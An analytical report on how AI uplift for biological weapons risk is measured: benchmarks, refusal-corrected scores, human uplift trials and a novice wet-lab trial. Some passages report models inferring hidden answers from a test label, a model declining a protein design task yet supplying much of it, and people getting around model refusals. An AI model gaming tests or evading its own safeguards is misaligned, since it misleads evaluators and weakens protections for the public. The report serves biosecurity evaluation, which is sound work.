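SecureBio's second version of the VCT, VCT-v2, is more resistant to shortcuts. If shortcuts accounted for much of the original score, models should do worse on the new version. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on VCT-v2, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. These similar scores are good evidence that the shortcuts SecureBio addressed do not explain the models' lead over experts. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the new version could be easier in other respects and may still contain patterns that nobody has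 noticed.

Another problem is that a model may remember a test's questions and answers if they appear in its training data. Test developers usually guard against this by using unpublished material. OpenAI wrote the 60 questions in its tacit-knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has kept them private. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to make significant changes to several steps.

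OpenAI's newer tests require models to predict unpublished laboratory results. In one, the model receives measurements for about half of 411 variants of a well-studied human protein and predicts the rest. OpenAI scores the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, up from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Memorization helps little on this test because the experimental results have never been public. Once the scientists publish them, later models could memorize them, so OpenAI will need a steady supply of new data.

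Scores on such tests do not always rise with scores on knowledge benchmarks. In another OpenAI test, models predict how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble, and the score measures how closely the predicted ranking matches the true one. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, 0.529 and 0.528, while their VCT scores rose by six percentage points. The models may have made no progress at this kind of prediction, or they may all have used similar methods and reached the limit of what those methods can extract from the data.

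A test's set-up can reveal information about the answers even when its data is private. OpenAI used to give models five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, without telling them how many would bind. It later found that some interim versions of a model had worked out the number from a label in the testing software containing "single_true".

Such a leak could have greatly inflated scores, because a model that knew there was one right answer could solve a fifth of the tasks by guessing. In July, OpenAI reported results using pass@4, a measure that normally counts a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. Random guessing would solve about 59% of the tasks by that measure, almost double the 30% that OpenAI had set as its level of concern. GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, so the leak did not inflate its result. OpenAI has retired the test.

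OpenAI has also retired a DNA design test in which another AI model, rather than a laboratory experiment, judged the answers. As models improve, a higher score on such a test might mean that they are better at designing DNA, or only better at reproducing the judging model's mistakes.

Tests eventually become saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, and the best GPT-5.6 model did slightly worse on the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI thinks both tests may be saturated and the differences may be noise. A saturated test can still show that a new model is at least roughly as capable as an old one, but not how much more capable it is.

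The VCT is not saturated in this sense, since a model at 61% has plenty of room to improve. But the comparison with human experts is now much less useful. If the next model scores 70%, readers will know it answers more of these questions correctly, but the expert scores won't help them judge how much the extra nine points matter.

### What happens to refused questions

SecureBio's 61% is a refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions the model answered. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without OpenAI's biological classifiers, the separate systems that block hazardous exchanges. It notes that such scores don't measure how much help users can get with the normal safeguards in place.

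The correction makes no difference when a model refuses nothing, as with GPT-5.5 on the VCT. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT, so its corrected score, though higher than GPT-5.5's, was based on less than a tenth of the test. The questions it answered are unlikely to be a fair sample, because a model will presumably refuse the most sensitive ones first. SecureBio marks results on its charts when a model has refused more than a quarter of a benchmark.

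OpenAI uses a different correction, counting every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success. On the tacit-knowledge test, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 38 out of 60 (63%) to 54 out of 60 (90%). SecureBio's method would leave out the 16 questions that make up the difference, giving 38 out of 44 (86%). The expert baseline was 80%, so whether the model scores below or above the experts depends on how the tester treats refusals.

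OpenAI's choice is sensible for deciding whether a model might have a dangerous ability, because it produces an upper limit. But the 90% figure is not a measurement of the model's knowledge, since nearly a third of the successes it counts are assumed.

Testers can even find it hard to tell whether a model has refused. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a series of protein design tasks and found that the model sometimes declined, proposed a more benign alternative, and then supplied much of what the original task required. On several tasks, its accuracy was higher than the share of attempts it did not refuse. If testers exclude attempts marked as refusals, they miss help that a user would have received.

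Testing a version of the model with its safeguards off avoids most of these difficulties, but that version doesn't always score higher. On the test of 411 protein variants, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards-off version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score.

Readers can allow for such choices only if developers disclose them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting standard. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's 2026 system cards do give raw and adjusted scores side by side for several tests, which made the calculations above possible.

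### Agentic benchmarks

Agentic benchmarks are meant to test whether a model can plan, use software, notice mistakes and try again, as a real project requires.

In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an agent receives scientific papers about a biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's published performance. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, so at least one rebuilt tool outperformed the original.

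Developers might restrict access to a high-risk tool by withholding its code and weights, but still publish a paper about it. If an agent can rebuild most of the tool from the paper, withholding the code and weights gives less protection than it appears to. How much protection remains depends on whether the user can also obtain suitable training data and enough computing power.

ReproBAIT scores are easy to misread because 0% is not necessarily the right baseline. Suppose a published tool predicts correctly 90% of the time and a crude statistical method is correct 72% of the time. The crude method already achieves 80% of the published performance, so an agent that scores 80% may have rebuilt nothing of value. If the crude method were correct only 10% of the time, a score of 80% would be a considerable achievement.

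Results also depend on which tools the agent has to rebuild. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave that model an average of 82% in July. In September, OpenAI reported SecureBio's figures for a set of six tasks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69% and the safeguards-off version of GPT-6 Astra scored 83%. Astra therefore scored 14 points higher than Sol on the same tasks, but comparing its 83% with Sol's 82% from July would show a difference of only one point.

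SecureBio's protein design benchmark, ABLE, divides a project into nine tasks, from drawing up a plan to choosing the best of several designs. GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well as any other model on the tasks it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning. SecureBio also has an agentic test about DNA order screening. With safeguards off for both models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower on this test than GPT-6 Astra.

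An agent may fail for reasons that have little to do with biology. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 showed strong biological reasoning but sometimes made basic coding errors, such as submitting a script with faulty indentation. A person with modest programming skills could fix that in seconds, so a low agentic score may understate what the model and a user could do together. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. SecureBio's specialists thought GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

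Tests may also use tidier data than real research produces. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI created it because existing benchmarks use charts and images that scientists had selected for publication. Everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and a model that reads published figures well may struggle with these.

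OpenAI has begun to test abilities that are less like those covered by existing exams. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three such tests. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. For this test, OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. A model that could do this well might help researchers avoid wasted experiments, but it could also spare someone with bad intentions many rounds of trial and error.

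With only 21 results, however, Bio-Probe can detect only a large effect. If the predictions were yes-or-no and both answers were equally common, someone tossing a coin would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time. A model would therefore need at least 15 correct answers (71%) before readers could be reasonably confident that it was doing better than chance. Probability estimates carry somewhat more information than yes-or-no answers, but not enough to distinguish a good model from a slightly better one.

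EUREKA-Bench asks a model to invent and implement new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as predicting the stability of a protein. OpenAI measures the accuracy of each method and separately grades its novelty. Both are necessary because a model could score well on accuracy with a textbook method, or on novelty with a method that does not work. OpenAI reasons that open-ended scientific creativity might lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody has anticipated, and so nobody could write a specific test for them. That is plausible, but it also means that a high score would be little help in deciding which danger to prepare for.

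The third test, by Sequitur Research, examined how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. The model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its initial findings. This work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate simulated instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance once a run had begun.

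The simulation assumed an advanced facility with ample resources, so the result is most relevant to users who already have one and much less relevant to novices with improvised equipment. Real samples and instruments also fail in ways that a simulation's designers did not think to include.

OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test. Without one, it is hard to know whether a model that completed half of the project is cause for concern. If scientists and novices attempted the same simulated project, with and without the model, their results would give a basis for judging the model's performance. They would also show whether the model helps people who already know how to run a laboratory.

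## Does AI help people with written biology tasks?

Benchmarks test a model on its own, but a person using it may ask the wrong questions or miss its mistakes. So researchers also run trials in which people complete written biology tasks with and without AI. In recent trials, AI has improved what people write, sometimes by a large margin. But even trained biologists using the strongest models tested have not produced a plan that experts judged fully workable.

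### How a written trial works

The organisers randomly assign participants to use AI or only the internet, then give both groups the same task and time limit. Time limits have ranged from a few hours to 80 hours per person. Experts then mark the answers against a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should contain and the errors it should avoid. Ideally, the experts don't know which answers involved AI.

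These trials are expensive, and each one exposes more people to sensitive information. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI limited the number of participants partly for this reason, and based each task on a different topic so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Using separate topics was a sensible precaution, but it meant the trial could not show whether one person could complete every stage of a single project.

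### The first trials, in 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND test of two language models that were available in the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams of three spent up to seven weeks writing attack plans for fictional scenarios. The main comparison was between four teams that had only the internet and eight that also had one of the models. Eight experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9, discussed their disagreements, and then gave final scores. RAND combined the two kinds of score by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), so a high operational score could only partly make up for a very low biological one.

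Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), but the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful benefit. The published team scores give a 95% interval for the effect of having a model, from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8.

The make-up of the team seemed to matter more than access to AI. Two additional teams had a model but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored only 2.12 and 1.25. Another, whose members were skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all. Mouton and colleagues attribute this mainly to the team's diligent reading of scientific papers, not to the model. The score is somewhat inflated because the plan arrived late and skipped the experts' discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

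Both models had their usual safeguards. Most teams using one of them complained that it refused detailed questions, so they went back to searching the web. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what people could do if the safeguards failed.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored five tasks on a scale from 1 to 10. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 points among the students.

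The trial does not show whether AI helps experts more than students, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a version with the safeguards off, while the students had the ordinary one and spent a fair amount of time trying to work around its refusals. Giving some of the students the safeguards-off version would have helped separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards, though it would have been somewhat less secure.

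OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" because neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The correction reduces the risk of false alarms. Without it, researchers who make ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect where none exists. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics questioned whether the correction was appropriate here. OpenAI acknowledged that if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction, the gain would have been significant. The critics' objection has some force for an early-warning test, because missing a real danger may do much more harm than raising a false alarm, a point OpenAI also makes about such tests in general.

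The models in both trials are now more than three years old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. By 2025, RAND itself had published a different view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users. But their examples concern what models can explain and don't measure how much better people do with them.

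### Novices with several models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks, including four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked on six sets of questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long computing task, either with or without AI.

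Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answers against another's. The comparison group used ordinary web search with Google's AI summaries turned off.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the comparison group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates only when success is rare. If the comparison group had answered half the questions correctly, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant an increase from 50% to about 81%, or only 1.6 times as accurate.

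Even so, the effect is large, and novices with AI outscored novices without it on seven of the eight sets. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%, in the same order. Expert scores were available for four sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, on which experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

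The experts, however, had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while novices had up to an hour and a half on each of these three tests. The results show that novices with AI and plenty of time can outscore experts who have neither, but not that AI gives a novice an expert's ability. The comparison is still relevant to misuse, since a malicious user may well have plenty of time.

On the eighth set, a long virology design task, participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made no difference because everyone had received the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. If so, AI may have helped on other tasks partly by finding the right source. But only about 15 people did this task, so the trial could also have missed a moderate gain.

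### When the model does better alone

On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using models, so many of the novices would have scored higher by copying its answers. The model scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about biology research, it scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for novices with AI.

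A trial with people measures the model and the user together, so its result is not an upper limit on what the model can contribute. A modest result may reflect poor use of a capable model, and novices could gain more from the same model as they learn how to ask it questions and when to trust it. A developer that relied only on human trials might judge a model safer than it will prove to be a year later.

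The participants did not know which model was best. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and 83% tried to verify what the models told them. People who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one may discard the right one when they check. The average model is arguably a fairer comparison than the best one. It scored 41.1% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, almost exactly the same as the novices with AI.

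The novices clearly beat the models on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. They scored 27.8%, and the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add more value when a task is open-ended. But leaked answers could explain some of the lead, because a few participants found questions from this test and from LAB-Bench posted online. The researchers stopped collecting data for Humanity's Last Exam early as a result.

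In the trial, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting around safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse, but the figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It comes from an automated analysis of participants' written comments, and some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The same analysis detected refusals by a language model in the comments of 22% of the comparison group, who were not supposed to be using one, so its labels are evidently unreliable. Many of the questions were also about general laboratory work, which there is little reason for safeguards to block.

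### Anthropic's trials with biologists

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. The institute evidently did not count OpenAI's older GPT-4 trial. In the Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results.

Anthropic has also run trials with PhD-level biologists to test whether a model can supply specialist knowledge that they lack. The participants write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders award up to 18 points against a rubric and count "critical failures", errors that would each ruin the whole procedure. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results for three models. The comparison groups' scores in the table are calculated from the published ratios.

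| Model | Score with the model | Score of comparison group | Ratio | Difference | Critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 0.22 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 0.33 | 5.8 |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio rose by 8%, while the difference rose by nearly half. The comparison group also did better, probably because Anthropic allowed four days instead of two, and this partly explains why the ratio rose less than the difference.

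Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. Opus 4.5's ratio was just under 2. It would have been above 2 if the comparison group had scored about half a percentage point lower, which is not a meaningful difference in a trial with 21 people.

In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a similar trial using a version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The 12 biologists who used it averaged 4.3 critical failures, and their protocols were significantly better than those of the six in the comparison group. Their average score was reportedly 0.64, compared with 0.37 without the model. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical failures.

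Whether this was progress depends on the measure. The reported scores give a ratio of about 1.7, lower than for Opus 4.5, but the number of critical failures also fell. Participants had three days instead of four, and the groups were small, so both trends are uncertain.

The average of 4.3 critical failures would have met Anthropic's earlier threshold of 4.5, but Anthropic set the threshold for this trial at 1.8. It had warned that the original thresholds were very conservative and might change, and a protocol with four critical failures would not work. Still, readers who see only the later system card would not learn that the result met a threshold Anthropic once considered important.

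Anthropic also had the model attempt the task alone as an agent. Its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, and all scored at or above the median for biologists using the model. Zhang and colleagues' finding therefore does not seem limited to novices, although five attempts is a small sample.

In a second trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to write a more open-ended plan using Mythos Preview. The graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, which could make a bad plan longer and more convincing. All ten participants had access to the model, so the graders had to estimate the uplift rather than measure it against a comparison group.

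Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports a version with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled at using language models. This is closer to how a serious group might work. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps. Self-reported uplift is a weak measure, because people may credit a model with ideas they would have found anyway, or fail to notice where it misled them.

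In one exercise, six biologists each spent 16 hours working with a language model expert and Mythos 5 on protecting a crop from disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

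Anthropic suggests that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but if all six teams had been equally good, two generalist teams would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been. The time saved is also only the graders' guess. The result justifies repeating the exercise with more teams and a comparison group.

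### From a better answer to a workable plan

Higher marks don't necessarily mean that a person could do more, partly because thorough written answers can score higher on a rubric. OpenAI found that responses written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and contain more relevant detail, but it could not tell whether those participants had found more information or only recorded more of it. Zhang and colleagues' participants also wrote more with AI, by about 38 words per answer on average, and slightly less clearly.

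The same problem can make a model look worse. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 working alone, it scored 0.77 on a virology task, compared with 0.82 for the older Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter responses that skipped small steps that earned points on the rubric, and does not think the newer model is less capable.

Rubrics also differ in how they treat mistakes. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the task, because the early failure would make them useless. Walsh points out that a participant who made one early error and got everything else right could therefore score about the same as someone who got nothing right. Yet the first participant might be one correction away from success. Recording which steps people got wrong, as well as their total scores, would show that difference.

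Average scores are particularly misleading when a single error ruins a protocol. Suppose a protocol is equally likely to fail at each of Anthropic's 18 critical points, and the failures are independent. With an average of 5.8 failures, about one protocol in 1,000 would have none. Reducing the average to 4.3 would be a clear improvement, but only about seven in 1,000 would have none. At an average of 1.8, about 150 in 1,000 would. Real failures are probably not independent, but the example shows how the number of workable protocols could stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise quickly.

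Participants' motivation also differs from that of the people they are meant to represent. Zhang and colleagues argue that most participants in the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were paid hourly with no bonus for good answers. For the same reason, they had little incentive to do their best. In RAND's trial, one team without AI used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario, and scored lower than both AI-assisted teams with the same scenario. A determined person might keep going for months, with or without AI. That could reduce the uplift if people without AI eventually found the same information, or increase it if people with AI corrected the model's mistakes.

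Finally, someone would have to carry out the plan. Anthropic acknowledges that how well people write a protocol may correlate poorly with how well they execute it. It also acknowledges that even a perfect score would leave a significant gap between writing the protocol and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult for experts too. Only laboratory trials can measure how much AI helps people carry it out.

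## Does AI help novices in a real laboratory?

In the largest public laboratory trial, AI did not measurably increase the number of novices who finished the work. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Participants with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a near-doubling of the completion rate. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains on written tasks with models from the same period.

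### How the Active Site trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 153 people spent eight weeks attempting five laboratory tasks. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to a comparison group.

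The trial's three "core" tasks together represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and they could try as often as they liked. The comparison group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in this group later reported occasional use of AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

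The AI group had the same online resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous exchanges. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups.

The researchers preregistered the trial, publicly committing to a main outcome before participants started work, so that they could not choose the most striking result afterwards. The staff who assessed the samples and analysed the data did not know which group each participant belonged to. Two coordinators did know, but they only collected samples. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the threshold for success on one task. This would normally be suspicious, but they made the change before learning who was in which group, so they could not have used it to favour either group.

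The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the comparison group (6.6%). The one-sided P-value was 0.759, which means that chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three-quarters of the time.

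The results for individual tasks, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports them, leaned the other way.

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
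| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The largest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, with success rates of 80% with AI and 63% without (P = 0.025). This second result calls for some caution because access to AI may have affected who stayed, so excluding dropouts weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, which raises the risk of a false positive.

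Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 they tracked. Active Site's shorter summary gives 16 of 17, apparently because it counts the steps differently. These results are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step in a task had already passed the earlier ones. If AI mainly helped people get started, that could raise the group's completion rate at every later step.

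The researchers then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind (0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related. It is still probably the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests that AI gave a modest benefit but may have given none.

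### Why nine completions cannot settle the question

Only nine participants finished, so the main result depends heavily on chance. If one more person in the AI group had finished and one fewer in the comparison group, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, 6.5% to 5.3%.

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of finishing by about three-quarters or making people more than two and a half times as likely to finish.

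Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected if it was real. Pilot work had suggested that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap large enough to detect with only about 75 people per group. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected.

Because only 6.6% of the comparison group finished, the researchers calculate that the trial had just 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It would have missed an effect of that size nearly two times in three. Power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, was still only 73%.

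Five people in the comparison group finished, so 13 people in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. Based on the formula used in the original plan, a trial would need roughly 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The 95% interval for the AI group's own completion rate runs from about 2% to 13%, which excludes the 40% the researchers had planned for. AI therefore did not make novices broadly competent, at least with these models, these participants and eight weeks of work.

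### What forecasters had expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before they knew the results. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Completion with internet only | Completion with AI |
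|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how many novices would finish, with or without AI. The median forecast for novices with AI was 27%, about twice the highest rate the trial's data plausibly support.

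Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, largely because they overestimated what novices could do without AI. Their medians imply that AI would make novices 1.3 times as likely to finish. The trial's pooled estimate was also about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2. The virologists may therefore have judged AI's effect reasonably well but underestimated the difficulty of the work, which is surprising given their expertise. There were only 17 virologists, though, so this could be due to chance.

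Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. That seems proportionate, since the trial ruled out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

One natural explanation for the result is that the models gave good advice that novices lacked the manual skill to carry out. The original data seemed to support this for the DNA task, the only one on which the AI group did worse than the comparison group. Before starting the bench work, participants had to make some choices that they could work out entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the trial counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task. On those figures, 44 people made the right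 choices but did not complete the task.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that points to a different conclusion. Many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were correct, so the analysts read the participants' notebooks to find out what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong materials, and another four had used the right materials with an unsuitable method. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked.

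Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed, 31 made a choice in their last attempt that would have caused it to fail regardless of their manual skill. The other 17 made workable choices but still failed.

The transcripts suggest that the models were often to blame for participants' wrong choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and responded poorly to badly written prompts. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often made errors on this task. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the comparison group but were no more likely to request the right ones. This is consistent with the models making people faster and more confident but not more accurate.

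The reanalysis also changes the estimate of how hard the bench work was. Dividing the 12 successes by 29 instead of 56 raises the success rate from 21% to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate could be "as high as" 41%. It makes sense to treat this as the upper end of the range, because the 29 people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than the others, and so more likely to succeed at the bench. The other 31 might have succeeded less often even if they had received the right answers.

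Relying on the last attempt could also inflate the rate. The reanalysis would count someone as having chosen wrongly if they first made the right choice, failed because of poor technique, and then switched to a wrong choice in the hope of fixing the problem. Because participants could try repeatedly, 41% is the share of people who eventually succeeded, not the chance of success on a single attempt. The sample is also small, with 12 successes out of 29, so the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

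If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to make workable choices, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. That would have doubled the AI group's success rate on this task, from 16% to 32%. But the effect on the main result would have been limited, because only 18% of the AI group produced the harmless virus. Unless that figure also improved, no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks.

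If manual skill is what holds novices back, better models may help only slowly, but if the obstacle is wrong answers to questions that can be solved on a computer, the next model could remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift.

### How much protection does tacit knowledge give?

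The trial and its reanalysis bear on a long-running dispute about tacit knowledge. If a dangerous project depends on skills that nobody can write down, even a model trained on everything ever written will lack skills the project needs.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues from historical examples in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. In one, a Soviet institute designed a biological weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production site elsewhere. The staff there were not novices, but they could not make the weapon until the designers came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to local conditions took another three years.

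Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects to treating tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that a model could learn and pass on. Some of this knowledge belongs to individuals who may not realise they have it, some exists only in a team, and some lies in how an organisation works. A novice who lacks all of this cannot tell good AI advice from bad, and even perfect instructions do not give a novice the skill to carry them out. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* emphasises that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire through hands-on mentoring.

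Revill and Jefferson argue that advances in information and communications technology have already partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI meaningfully lowers the barrier that remains. The best argument that it does is that people can now learn much of what used to require a mentor from videos or from conversations with a model. They can describe a failed experiment to the model, or send it a photograph, and ask what went wrong. And a novice needs only enough skill to succeed once after many attempts.

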